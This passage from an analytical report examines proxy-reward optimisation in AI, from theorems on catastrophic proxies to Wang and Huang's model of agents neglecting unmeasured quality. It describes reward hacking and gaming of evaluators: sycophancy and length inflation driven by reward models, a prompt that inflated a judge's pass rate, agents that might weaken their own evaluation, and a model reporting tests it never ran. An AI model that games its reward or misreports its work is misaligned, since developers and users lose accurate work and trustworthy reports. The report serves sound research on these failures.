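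The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Theorem 1 already shows that the omitted attributes fall to their minimum values, so the condition adds only that this outcome is worse than the current state. Still, it replaces an abstract question about compact sets with one a designer can try to answer, which is whether any amount of what the proxy rewards could make up for losing the omitted attribute entirely. The answer is probably no for food but may well be yes for the variety of a playlist.

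Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run. They don't show how fast omitted attributes fall, and other influences on the world might keep those attributes from ever reaching their minimum values.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Leaving attributes out is only one way to simplify an objective. In Neth's example, the true objective is a weighted sum with unknown weights, and someone uses an unweighted sum instead. This proxy depends on every attribute, so neither of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems applies to it. Neth treats this as a limit on the model's scope but still considers omission worth studying, because people often cannot measure everything they value.

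Theorem 1 also applies when people care only about x but reward y because the two usually go together, since its proof never uses the assumption that the true value rises with every attribute. If x and y compete for resources, optimising for y drives x to its minimum, and the correlation that justified rewarding y disappears.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that respond to every attribute. They start from a general definition of an optimiser, which takes a target function, a starting probability for each state of the world and a number for optimising power, and returns new probabilities. At zero power, the probabilities must stay the same. As power increases, the average value of the target must never fall. As power grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any level below the target's highest value must approach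 1. (A further condition on the average follows from these when the target has upper and lower limits.) Exponential reweighting, the idealised training rule that Shapira and colleagues use, satisfies this definition, and so does jumping straight to the best state.

A proxy is η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities that gives each state a nonzero probability, unlimited optimisation brings the average true value down to η or lower. It is called catastrophic if η is the lowest possible true value.

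Cross and colleagues prove that, for attributes that vary within limits, an η-catastrophic proxy that rises with every attribute exists if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or less. On the Pareto frontier, no attribute can rise unless another falls. In their example, a restaurant agent is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both still leads the agent to buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

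In the 100-unit example, even a proxy that covers both attributes can lead to the worst outcome on the frontier. The frontier contains every division that uses all 100 units, and with square-root utility the worst of these puts everything into one attribute, for a true value of 10. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1.1 for each unit of the first attribute and 1 for each unit of the second. The weights are almost equal, but the reward per unit never diminishes, so the agent puts all 100 units into the first attribute, as it would if the designer had forgotten the second. A proxy with the right square-root shape does much better even with badly wrong weights. If it weights the first attribute three times as heavily as the second, the agent divides its effort 90–10 and the true value is 12.6, about 11% below the best (own calculation).

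The theorem only partly answers Neth's point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, whereas Cross and colleagues show only that at least one proxy that omits nothing is harmful. Including every attribute also has some benefit, because a full optimiser then always ends on the frontier. In the example, it never leaves both attributes at zero, which would be the worst state.

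### How small an error lets a catastrophe through

Cross and colleagues also drop the attributes and ask how accurate a proxy must be. They imagine developers who release an agent only if its values differ from the true ones in at most a fraction β of all states. Values run from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best.

Their railway example has two trains approaching a junction with two switches, which gives four possible settings. If both trains turn, they crash.

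| Setting | True value | Proxy value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three settings out of four, and a full optimiser chooses the crash. Theorem 4.1 generalises the example. If the true objective gives no state a perfect 1 and does not value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the check exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. A single error on the worst state is enough. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so to rule out a catastrophic proxy, developers would have to require an error rate below 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1%), which means no errors at all.

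Theorem 4.2 covers true objectives that give at least one state a perfect 1 and use at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy must then overvalue the worst state and undervalue every perfect state, so the threshold rises to the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. In the railway example, if letting both trains go straight were worth 1 instead of 0.9, the threshold would rise from 25% to 50% (own calculation).

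When states vary continuously, no threshold is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. Suppose developers tolerate small differences in value and require larger ones to be rare among randomly sampled states. Cross and colleagues build such a proxy by adding a narrow spike at the worst state and making some smaller adjustments. The spike can be so thin that random sampling almost never lands on it.

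Both constructions assume that developers sample states without regard to how dangerous they are. A developer who deliberately checked the crash setting would reject the proxy in the table. One error elsewhere could then, at worst, make the agent turn train 1, which has a true value of 0.4 (own calculation). In a continuous world, checking the exact worst state would rule out total catastrophe, but a spike right beside it could still lead to an outcome almost as bad.

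### From a possible proxy to a likely one

None of these results gives the probability that training will produce a catastrophic proxy, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that under a strict check the most natural proxies would be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophic proxy would require a probability for each proxy that training might yield. They consider probabilities that favour simple functions, but point out that one can make any given function as likely or unlikely as one likes by choosing the programming language used to measure simplicity.

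A reward error that makes the agent prefer the crash can be possible but unlikely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one of the four railway values, picked at random, is replaced by a random number between 0 and 1. The crash becomes the top-rated setting only if the error falls on it (1 chance in 4) and the new value exceeds 0.9 (1 in 10), which gives a probability of 2.5%. In another 22.5% of cases the agent prefers some other inferior setting, and in the remaining 75% the error does no harm (own calculation).

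Random errors have a different effect in larger worlds. With ten switches, a best true value of 0.9 and ten random errors that miss the best setting, there is a 65% chance that some wrongly valued setting outscores all the others. Optimisation then picks that setting because of the error. It could be almost any of the 1,024 settings, so it is very unlikely to be the worst one (own calculation). Real training errors are presumably not random in this way and could cluster in safer or more dangerous settings.

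Whether an arbitrary state counts as a catastrophe depends on how good things were before. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues criticise definitions that equate catastrophe with the worst possible outcome, including the one Cross and colleagues use, because only a malicious agent would aim for that outcome. They instead compare performance with "orthogonal value", the value of a course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences. Suppose a player of Minecraft, a block-building game, spends a long time building a city, and a random arrangement of blocks replaces it. That loss is catastrophic by their measure, even though a player with a phobia of spiders would find a city of spider-shaped buildings far worse. A proxy that leads to an arbitrary state can therefore be catastrophic by their definition but not by that of Cross and colleagues.

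Optimising a catastrophic proxy may also improve outcomes at first, since the definition concerns only unlimited optimisation. Suppose an untrained railway agent chooses the crash once in 1,000 times and the other three settings equally often. If its choices are exponentially reweighted using the proxy in the table, the average true value rises from 0.67 to 0.87 at an optimisation pressure of 10, then falls to 0.62 at 50 and 0.01 at 100 (own calculation). Cross and colleagues therefore favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose among the top-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

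In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show that harm is the expected result. They treat both the true objective and the proxy as random, and average the true value that a highly capable agent achieves by maximising the proxy. They claim that under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads such an agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They measure this information in bits, and a choice between two given outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a million human comparisons convey at most a million bits.

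This comes closer to a claim about likelihood, but it needs assumptions about the world as well as about the proxy. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where an agent that knows nothing is harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, and where a very capable agent pursuing a reward unrelated to human wishes destroys most of what people value. Readers who doubt that the capable agent would do so much damage have little reason to accept the conclusion. The same three researchers dropped a similar yardstick when they wrote *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* because it depended on facts about the environment that are not obvious.

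## The 2026 argument that agents neglect unmeasured quality

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent values only what its proxy rewards. Wang and Huang prove that even an agent that partly shares the true objective puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't measure. Most of their model comes from the economics of employment, where the same problem arises with pay.

### Workers with several tasks

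An employer can rarely see everything an employee does. Economists call the employer the principal and the employee the agent, and ask which pay scheme gets the agent to do what the principal wants. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, gives a compact version of this problem for several tasks. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and more effort costs the agent more. The principal sees only a noisy signal of the effort on each task and pays a fixed rate per unit of each signal. The agent picks the efforts that maximise expected pay minus the cost of effort.

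In this version every task has a signal, and each signal is right on average. Zuo proves that if multiplying all efforts by c multiplies the agent's cost by cᵏ, the principal should pay for each task at its true value divided by k. When k = 2, the agent earns half of what each task is worth. The agent works less than would be ideal but divides the work among the tasks in the ideal proportions (own calculation). Noise alone therefore does not make the agent favour one task over another, but a lack of signals for some tasks does.

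*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) introduces this problem with a dispute about whether teachers' pay should depend on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to spend more time on the narrow skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Factories face a similar problem when they pay by the piece, because workers may produce more items of lower quality or neglect the machines they share.

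The model has a simple formula for the teachers' case. Suppose tests measure basic skills, nothing measures higher-order thinking, and teachers would teach some of both without any bonus. If the tests are free of noise, the best rate of pay for basic skills is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × s

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, and s is how much effort a teacher takes away from thinking skills for each extra unit on basic skills. If both values are 1 and s is 0.4, the best rate is 0.6. If B₂ is 3 instead, the best rate is −0.2, so the school should penalise good test results even though basic skills are valuable (own calculation). A teacher who can lower scores at will would do so to avoid the penalty, and Holmström and Milgrom note that the best choice may then be no incentive, even with a perfectly reliable test. When teaching one skill makes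 it easier to teach the other, s is negative and the school should pay more than B₁.

Their Proposition 1 is about a homeowner who hires a contractor. A job done without any attention to detail is worthless, but the homeowner can measure only whether the work finishes on time. The contractor is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and needs extra pay only beyond that. On a fixed wage, the contractor works those hours and will divide them however the homeowner asks. If there is any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor loses money by spending time on detail, so they spend none and the homeowner gets nothing of value. A penalty for punctuality fails too, because the contractor ignores the deadline and works fewer hours. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage.

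The contractor's behaviour changes abruptly because, on a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't care how to divide the hours. A contractor who took some pride in the details would come to neglect them more gradually as the bonus grew. Wang and Huang's agent resembles this second contractor.

Holmström and Milgrom thought their model helped explain why explicit incentives were so rare in real contracts. In the fast-food chains they describe, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, which a manager with an equally strong sales incentive would lack. This pattern fits the model, though other explanations could also fit. In a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Prendergast (1999) gives the general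 prediction that employers will typically not use explicit contracts to evaluate complex jobs.

### Noise and distortion

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studies contracts that pay the agent for something other than the principal's objective. Such contracts generally fail to give ideal incentives, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. In his model, the agent knows more about the circumstances than the principal. For example, a repair company might pay a technician for each job completed. Some faults need a quick fix and others need a careful diagnosis, but only the technician can tell which. The technician will hurry through the faults that need diagnosis, because taking care would make those repairs much more valuable without raising the pay.

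Holmström and Milgrom show that this is another form of the multitask problem. We can treat effort on easy faults and effort on hard faults as two tasks that the company cannot tell apart.

A later paper, Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), describes a performance measure by two numbers, risk and distortion. Risk is how much the measure varies for reasons outside the agent's control. Distortion is how far the measure directs effort away from what the principal values. We can picture distortion as the angle between two arrows. The coordinates of one are the true values of the tasks, and the coordinates of the other are the amounts by which effort on each task raises the measure. Baker uses the cosine of this angle, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and there is no distortion, and 0 when they are at right angles.

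Suppose two tasks are each worth 1 per unit of effort, and the agent's cost is half the sum of the squared efforts. The ideal is 1 unit of effort on each, which produces a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1. If the measure responds only to the first task, the best the principal can do is pay 1 per unit. The agent then puts 1 unit into the first task and none into the second, for a net gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The angle between the arrows is 45 degrees, and its squared cosine is 0.5, which equals the fraction of the ideal net gain that remains (own calculation).

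In AI training, distortion is usually a more lasting problem than random noise, because averaging over many examples removes much of the noise in a reward but does not reduce the distortion.

### From wages to training rewards

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this theory to AI before Wang and Huang did. It notes that designers often treat a job as one task when it is several. A robot that fetches coffee must also avoid hurting the people in the break room. Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is much harder. The paper warns that improving performance on a measurable task may worsen it on an unmeasurable one. Wang and Huang add a formal model of an AI agent and use it to predict which qualities will suffer.

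The main terms carry over roughly as follows.

| Term | In a job | In a trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort | Time and attention that a worker divides among tasks | Anything in limited supply, such as words in an answer, reasoning steps or calls to software tools |
| Measurement | Test scores, items produced, sales | Scores from human raters, automated tests or a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) |
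| Incentive | Extra pay for each unit of measured performance | How strongly training shifts behaviour towards outputs with higher scores |

Some parts of the economic model don't apply to language models. A language model earns no wage, and nobody has to compensate it for taking risks or working long hours. Wang and Huang replace the worker's dislike of effort with a fixed budget, so the agent only chooses how to divide that budget. Describing a trained model as maximising a weighted sum doesn't require it to have wishes.

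### Five axioms and a model

Wang and Huang start from five axioms, which say in plain words:

1. The quality of an output has several dimensions.
2. Any evaluation measures fewer dimensions than there are.
3. Training works, in the sense that the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. Tools interact, so the number of quality dimensions grows faster than the number of tools.

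The fifth axiom matters for a second result, about agents with many tools, and plays no part in Proposition 1.

The axioms do not determine, for instance, how strongly behaviour responds to the evaluation, so Wang and Huang add a specific model with three main parts.

The first part is the true objective, which is the weighted sum w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, where each q is the level of one quality dimension and each w is a positive number showing how much the designer cares about that dimension.

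The second part is production, where the quality of each dimension depends only on the effort put into it, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The first bit of effort in a dimension is extremely productive, so the agent puts some effort into every dimension it gives any weight (an interior solution).

The third part is the agent's own objective. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the true objective, where λ, the alignment gap, lies between 0 and 1. The evaluation rewards each measured dimension at a rate r. Adding the two together gives the effective weight, which is what the agent acts on:

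- Measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w
- Unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

The agent fully shares the designer's objective at λ = 0, and at λ = 1 it follows only the evaluation, like the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. For values in between, the agent puts effort into an unmeasured dimension only because it partly shares the designer's objective.

This setup explains why Wang and Huang say their result holds for every method of alignment training. Whether developers use human ratings, written principles or something else, the method enters the model only through λ and the rates r. The argument therefore applies to a method only if these few numbers capture what training with it does.

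### Proposition 1 and its proof

Under Proposition 1, the agent puts less effort into every unmeasured dimension than in the first-best, so the true value falls short of the first-best. This result requires λ to be above 0 and at least one measured dimension to earn a positive reward.

The proof compares two ways of dividing the same budget. In the first-best division, the last unit of effort must add the same true value, m, in every dimension. Otherwise, moving a unit from a dimension where it adds less to one where it adds more would raise the total.

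The agent balances its effort in the same way but uses the effective weights. Dividing each effective weight by the true weight shows how strongly the agent values that dimension compared with the designer. This ratio is 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension and 1 − λ + λr/w for a measured one, so unmeasured dimensions have the lowest ratio whenever r is positive.

Now suppose that some unmeasured dimension received at least as much effort as in the first-best.

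- Because returns diminish, the last unit of effort there adds at most m to the true value. By the agent's own weights it adds at most (1 − λ)m.
- The agent's last unit must count equally in every dimension by those weights, so it counts for at most (1 − λ)m everywhere.
- Every other dimension has a ratio of at least 1 − λ, so the last unit there also adds at most m to the true value. Since returns diminish, each of these dimensions must receive at least as much effort as in the first-best.
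- Measured dimensions with a positive reward have a strictly higher ratio, so they must receive strictly more.

No dimension would then receive less effort than in the first-best, and at least one would receive more, so the total would exceed the budget. That is impossible, so every unmeasured dimension must lose effort. Because returns diminish, only one division of effort reaches the highest true value. The agent divides its effort differently, so its division must be worth less.

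An agent can also put less effort into a measured dimension if the evaluation heavily underweights it relative to the others. The proposition guarantees only that the measured dimensions gain effort as a group.

If the evaluation measured nothing, every ratio would be 1 − λ and the agent would choose the first-best, much as the contractor does on a fixed wage. Neglect appears when the evaluation rewards some dimensions and not others. The next section examines gaps and hidden conditions in the proof.

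### How much value the agent loses

Proposition 1 gives the direction of the error but not its size. To calculate the size, take the square-root example from the previous section, with 100 units of effort, one measured dimension and one unmeasured. Each has a true weight of 1, and r = 1. The effective weights are then 1 for the measured dimension and 1 − λ for the unmeasured one, and the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights (own calculation).

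| Alignment gap λ | Effort on measured and unmeasured dimensions | True value | Loss compared with first-best | Angle between true and effective weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 14.1 | none | 0° |
| 0.1 | 55 and 45 | 14.1 | 0.1% | 3° |
| 0.5 | 80 and 20 | 13.4 | 5% | 18° |
| 0.9 | 99 and 1 | 10.9 | 23% | 39° |
| 1 | 100 and 0 | 10.0 | 29% | 45° |

The row for λ = 0.5 also illustrates the proof. At an even split, another unit of effort adds about 0.071 to the true value in either dimension, but the agent's weights reduce this to 0.035 in the unmeasured one. The agent therefore shifts effort to the measured dimension until the weighted gain is 0.056 in both, which happens with 80 units in the measured dimension and 20 in the unmeasured one.

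By then the unmeasured dimension has lost more than half its effort, but the true value has fallen by only 5%, because the first units of effort the agent moves add nearly as much value elsewhere. The loss becomes serious only when the agent moves effort that would have added much more value in the unmeasured dimension.

With square-root production, the share of value that the agent keeps is exactly the cosine of the angle in the last column. The reason is geometric. If quality is the square root of effort, the squares of the qualities add up to the budget, so every way of spending the whole budget is a point on a circle, or on a sphere if there are more dimensions. The designer's best point lies in the direction of the true weights, and the agent's lies in the direction of the effective weights. The true value of the agent's point is therefore the first-best value times the cosine of the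 angle between them. At λ = 0.9, for example:

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0.1) / (√2 × √1.01) = 0.77

This is the same cosine that Baker uses, but in the earlier example, where effort is a burden to the agent, the remaining share was the cosine squared. The principal in that example also chooses how strong to make the incentive, and a distorted measure makes it best to induce less effort overall. Wang and Huang's agent always uses its full effort budget, so only the direction of its effort can be wrong.

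Under the formula, the loss depends on how important the unmeasured dimension is and how many dimensions are measured. If the unmeasured dimension had a true weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the loss at λ = 0.9 would be 0.4%. With ten equally important dimensions, each earning r = 1 if measured, an agent at λ = 0.9 loses 42% when the evaluation measures one of them and 4% when it measures nine (own calculation).

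The value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of r. An agent with λ = 0.5 and r = 9 has effective weights of 5 and 0.5. These have the same ratio as the weights of 1 and 0.1 in the table's fourth row, so this agent also splits its effort 99–1. A "half aligned" agent may therefore behave almost as if it followed the evaluation alone.

The exact figures also depend on using a square root to convert effort into quality. With a logarithm instead, the agent would split its effort in proportion to the effective weights themselves, and λ = 0.9 would give a 91–9 split. Proposition 1 covers both cases, but a developer needs to know how effort turns into quality to calculate the size of the shortfall.

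### The distortion index

Wang and Huang give a name to the ratio at the centre of the proof. The distortion index D of a quality dimension is its effective weight divided by its true weight:

- Measured dimension: D = (λr + (1 − λ)w) / w
- Unmeasured dimension: D = 1 − λ

The agent may put too much effort into a dimension with a high index and neglect one with a low index. If the objectives aren't weighted sums, Wang and Huang replace each weight with the slope of the objective at the agent's solution, and the results hold only near that solution.

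Wang and Huang consider the index their main advance on the economics. An employer can't look inside a worker's head, but developers often have full access to the reward model and can calculate how its score changes as an output changes. Without that access, they can alter outputs and see how the score responds. Wang and Huang propose that developers list the quality dimensions, ask experts or users how much each one matters, work out the reward rates and compute the index before release. Developers would then add monitoring, or adjust the reward, where the index is very high or very low.

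Wang and Huang use this framework to explain why models are sycophantic and tend to write long answers. In an invented example, an assistant's developer cares about four things, but the reward model overvalues agreeable tone and length and gives no credit for correcting a user's mistakes. The alignment gap is 0.8, and quality is again the square root of effort (own calculation).

| Quality dimension | True weight w | Reward rate r | Distortion index D | Share of effort in first-best | Share the agent gives |
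| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 45% | 46% |
| Agreeable tone | 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 5% | 35% |
| Length and detail | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 5% | 17% |
| Correcting the user | 3 | unmeasured | 0.2 | 45% | 2% |

The assistant spends over half its effort on pleasant tone and length, compared with a tenth in the first-best. It almost never corrects the user. Its accuracy is slightly better than in the first-best, so a developer who tested only accuracy would find nothing wrong. The assistant provides 23% less value than the first-best.

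Whether a dimension receives too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions, not on whether the index is above or below 1. With square-root production, the dividing line is the length of the arrow of effective weights divided by the length of the arrow of true weights. In the earlier two-dimension example with λ = 0.5, that line is 0.79 (own calculation), so the measured dimension, with an index of exactly 1, receives 80 units instead of 50.

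The index is also difficult to use in practice, because developers can measure r but the procedure includes no step for estimating λ. They can still rank the dimensions without λ, since any value above 0 gives the same order as the ratio r/w. But they can't predict how severe the neglect will be, although Wang and Huang claim that the index predicts severity as well as direction. The index doesn't distinguish important omissions from trivial ones either, because every unmeasured dimension has the same index of 1 − λ. The ratio r/w also depends on the true weights, so any error in the developer's estimate of what users want carries over into the ranking.

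### A shortfall, but not a decline

Proposition 1 proves a shortfall from the first-best, not a decline in true value. In the model, the true value rises if the budget grows while everything else stays the same. Because returns diminish in every dimension, the agent spreads the extra effort across all of them, including the unmeasured ones. At λ = 0.9, increasing the budget in the two-dimension example from 100 to 400 units raises effort on the unmeasured dimension from 1 to 4 and doubles the true value from 10.9 to 21.9. The first-best also doubles, from 14.1 to 28.3, so the gap widens from 3.2 to 6.4 even though the designer is better off (own calculation). Wang and Huang also conjecture, without proof, that for more capable agents the true value keeps rising with the budget until the agent starts to weaken the evaluation itself.

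The model also cannot represent behaviour that is harmful in itself. Every quality dimension has a positive true weight, so a more agreeable tone always adds a little true value, and flattery does harm only by using up effort. But a flattering answer can do direct harm, as when the sycophantic GPT-4o update encouraged impulsive actions. Proposition 1 may understate the problem in such cases.

In the model, true value can still fall if training raises λ. With the budget fixed at 100 units, moving from λ = 0.5 to λ = 0.9 lowers it from 13.4 to 10.9. If the same training also made the agent more capable, a budget about 50% larger would cancel the loss (own calculation). Wang and Huang assume that training on human preferences tends to lower λ, because the agent takes on more of the designer's objective. But if the preference data favour flattery, training might raise λ by making the agent sycophantic.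 Proposition 1 treats λ as fixed, so it does not settle which effect to expect.

As of October 2026, Wang and Huang's paper is a preprint, and no reply or critique seems to have been published. The paper leaves tests of its quantitative predictions to later work. An experimental paper, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), calls Wang and Huang's model a theoretical counterpart to its "capture index", the share of a rise in proxy reward that a more trusted reward measure does not match. However, the capture index measures change since the start of optimisation, while Proposition 1 measures distance from the first-best, so a capture index of 0 would not rule out the shortfall that Wang and Huang describe.

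## Which assumptions the 2026 proof depends on

Proposition 1 holds in Wang and Huang's model as long as every quality dimension receives some effort, but it does not follow from their axioms alone. Relaxing the premises one at a time shows which ones the result depends on. Unless stated otherwise, the agent in the examples below has 100 units of effort, and the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort it receives. The numerical examples are this report's own calculations except where a source is named.

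### Fewer signals than qualities

Under Axiom 2, an evaluation condenses N quality dimensions into K numbers, with K smaller than N. Wang and Huang do not restrict how it does so.

Suppose a developer values accuracy and clarity equally, so the true objective is q₁ + q₂. A rater gives each answer a single score, which also equals q₁ + q₂. Axiom 2 holds because there are two dimensions and only one signal. The other axioms behind Proposition 1 hold too, because the effort budget is limited and a different score would change the agent's behaviour. But the agent maximises λ(q₁ + q₂) + (1 − λ)(q₁ + q₂), which equals q₁ + q₂ for any alignment gap λ. It splits its effort 50–50, which is the first-best allocation.

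The proof does not cover this case because its formula for effective weights assigns a reward rate to only K of the dimensions. Axiom 2 limits only how many numbers the evaluation produces. The proof requires that at least one quality affect none of those numbers, which is a much stronger assumption.

The number of dimensions also depends on how we label quality. If we call the sum of accuracy and clarity "helpfulness", there is one quality and one signal, and Wang and Huang agree that no distortion between dimensions can arise when N = 1. If we split the label in two, the proposition implies that the same agent, giving the same answers, must fall short. Wang and Huang acknowledge that N depends on how the analyst divides up quality, but reply that their results hold for any division as long as K is smaller than N. In this example, however, the division determines whether K is smaller than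 N.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a similar point about compression in general, that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering of outputs a task requires. Wahi's example is a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but doesn't change the ranking, so drawing more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one cannot systematically lower the true reward.

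### The holistic evaluator

Wang and Huang anticipate part of this objection, the claim that a single reward model can judge an agent's whole run at once without anyone listing the dimensions. They reply that such a model still outputs one number, so K = 1 however complex the model is inside. They cite the data processing inequality, the information-theory theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source, and conclude that K numbers carry at most on the order of K bits about the qualities. They add that with one score, an agent can optimise in only one direction, the one in which the score rises fastest. All directions at right angles to it are uncontrolled, so 1/N of quality space is under control.

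This reply proves too much, because it would also apply to a perfect reward. The true objective is a single number too, so if an agent received its exact value as the reward in a task with 100 quality dimensions, the same reasoning would count 99% of quality space as uncontrolled. Yet that agent would make the first-best choice. Directions at right angles to the score matter only if moving along them changes the true value. If the score and the true objective rise fastest in the same direction, a small step at right angles to it changes neither, so those directions don't need to be controlled.

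The claim about bits also fails, because how much information a number carries depends on its precision. A whole-number score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, but a score with more decimal places can carry more. For example, alternating the digits of two quality scores, 0.37 and 0.58, gives the single number 0.3578, from which both can be recovered. An agent also doesn't need to recover the separate qualities to choose the best output.

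Much of the trouble comes from using K in two senses. In the reply, K is the number of values the evaluator outputs, while in the formula for effective weights it is the number of qualities that earn a reward. Wang and Huang's own explanation of sycophancy uses a reward model with separate weights for accuracy and user satisfaction, so K = 2 in the formula's sense. An ordinary reward model with a single score would have K = 1 in the reply's sense.

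The proof needs K to have the meaning it has in the formula, where K = N for an evaluator that responds to every quality. Wang and Huang say that their framework does not apply when K = N. They think this can happen in formal verification, where a mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not in general AI.

Still, many evaluations of language models probably ignore some quality completely. For example, a grader given only the final answer has no way to check whether the model ran the tests it reports running. The premise is therefore reasonable for many systems, but it needs checking for each evaluation because the finite length of the signal doesn't establish it.

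The proof also assumes that the set of measured qualities is fixed, but *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows that random measurement can restore incentives for tasks outside a published evaluation.

### Scores that are nearly right

A defender of Proposition 1 can argue that no real score gives every quality exactly the right weight. This is hard to dispute, and it preserves part of the result. If every quality receives some effort and λ is above 0, the agent chooses the first-best only when the reward rates are proportional to the true weights. Otherwise there is a shortfall, and the quality with the lowest ratio of reward to true weight loses effort.

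That quality can be one the evaluation measures. For example, a developer may penalise long answers while still valuing some detail. The penalty gives detail a negative reward rate, so the agent can reduce its effort on detail more than its effort on a quality the evaluation ignores.

The loss can also be tiny under the rescued claim. In the table, accuracy and clarity each have a true weight of 1, the reward for accuracy is 1, and λ is 0.9.

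| Reward rate for clarity | Effort on accuracy and clarity | Loss compared with first-best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 and 50 | none |
| 0.8 | 60 and 40 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 77 and 23 | 4% |
| 0 | 99 and 1 | 23% |

Proposition 1 covers only the last row. With more qualities, moderate errors still cause only small losses. If a score overvalues five equally important qualities by 10% and undervalues another five by 10%, an agent that follows the score alone loses 0.5%. With errors of 30%, it loses 4%. Baker treats distortion as a matter of degree, which is more useful here than a theorem that only rules out a distortion of exactly zero.

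The loss can also vanish if the agent has few options. Suppose effort comes in two blocks of 50 units, so the agent can only choose 100–0, 50–50 or 0–100. An agent that follows the score alone then picks the even split as long as the score gives clarity a weight above 0.41, even though its true weight is 1. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on finite sets of policies describes the same kind of safety.

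Real scores can be much less accurate. Wahi reports that one prompt change in a production system raised its pass rate on a judge's test of reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Proposition 1 is about qualities that nobody measures, so it doesn't predict failures like this one, in which the judge assessed reasoning but did so badly.

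### Qualities that deserve no effort

Square-root production meets the Inada condition, which guarantees an interior solution, where the agent puts some effort into every dimension. Wang and Huang claim that, with or without this condition, the agent's division of effort differs from the first-best and is worth strictly less. A small example shows that both claims can fail.

Suppose quality is ln(1 + effort), the true weights are 10 for accuracy and 1 for formatting, and the agent has 5 units of effort. The evaluation measures only accuracy, at a reward rate of 10, and λ is 0.5. If all 5 units go to accuracy, further effort there would add value at a rate of 10/6, or about 1.7, while effort on formatting would add value at a rate of at most 1. The designer therefore wants no effort to go to formatting. The agent's effective weights are 10 and 0.5, so it also puts all its effort into accuracy,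 and the true value is 17.9, the same as under the designer's choice.

The error in the proof is the claim that weights in different proportions always lead to different divisions of effort. This is true of interior solutions, but two agents with different weights can have the same corner solution.

Wang and Huang argue that corners "strengthen rather than weaken our conclusions", because the agent abandons a quality completely instead of neglecting it. This argument works only if the designer would not have abandoned the quality too. In the example, the designer starts to want some formatting once the budget passes 9 units, while the agent ignores it until the budget reaches 19. At 15 units the agent falls short by about 0.3%. A weaker part of the proposition, that an unmeasured dimension never receives more effort than in the first-best, still holds at corners.

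For a single request to a language model, the best amount of effort to put into some qualities is often zero (a corner solution). A one-line answer about a train time, for example, doesn't need a table or a joke. But across everything a deployed model does, some unmeasured quality almost certainly deserves effort, so a defender of the proof can repair this gap fairly easily.

### Qualities that can be finished

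The model also assumes that extra effort always improves quality. Suppose instead that two qualities matter equally, each is complete after 30 units of effort, and the evaluation measures only one of them. An agent with 100 units and λ = 0.9 completes the measured quality first. It then completes the unmeasured one, because it still gives that quality a little weight and more effort on the measured one would gain nothing. Both qualities are complete with 40 units left over, so there is no loss.

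Axiom 4 requires only that the budget be finite, but the proof holds only if it is scarce. If the scarcity is moderate, the loss may be small. With a budget of 50 units, the agent gives 30 to the measured quality and 20 to the other, while the first-best allocation is 25 each. The loss is 0.5%, compared with 23% if the measured quality could absorb unlimited effort.

A language model can probably finish everything that matters when it converts a date or corrects a spelling. It is unlikely to do so in a research report or a large piece of software, where there is always something left to check. But an agent at λ = 1 has no reason to finish the work on a quality that isn't measured, even when extra effort has no downside.

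### Where the alignment gap comes from

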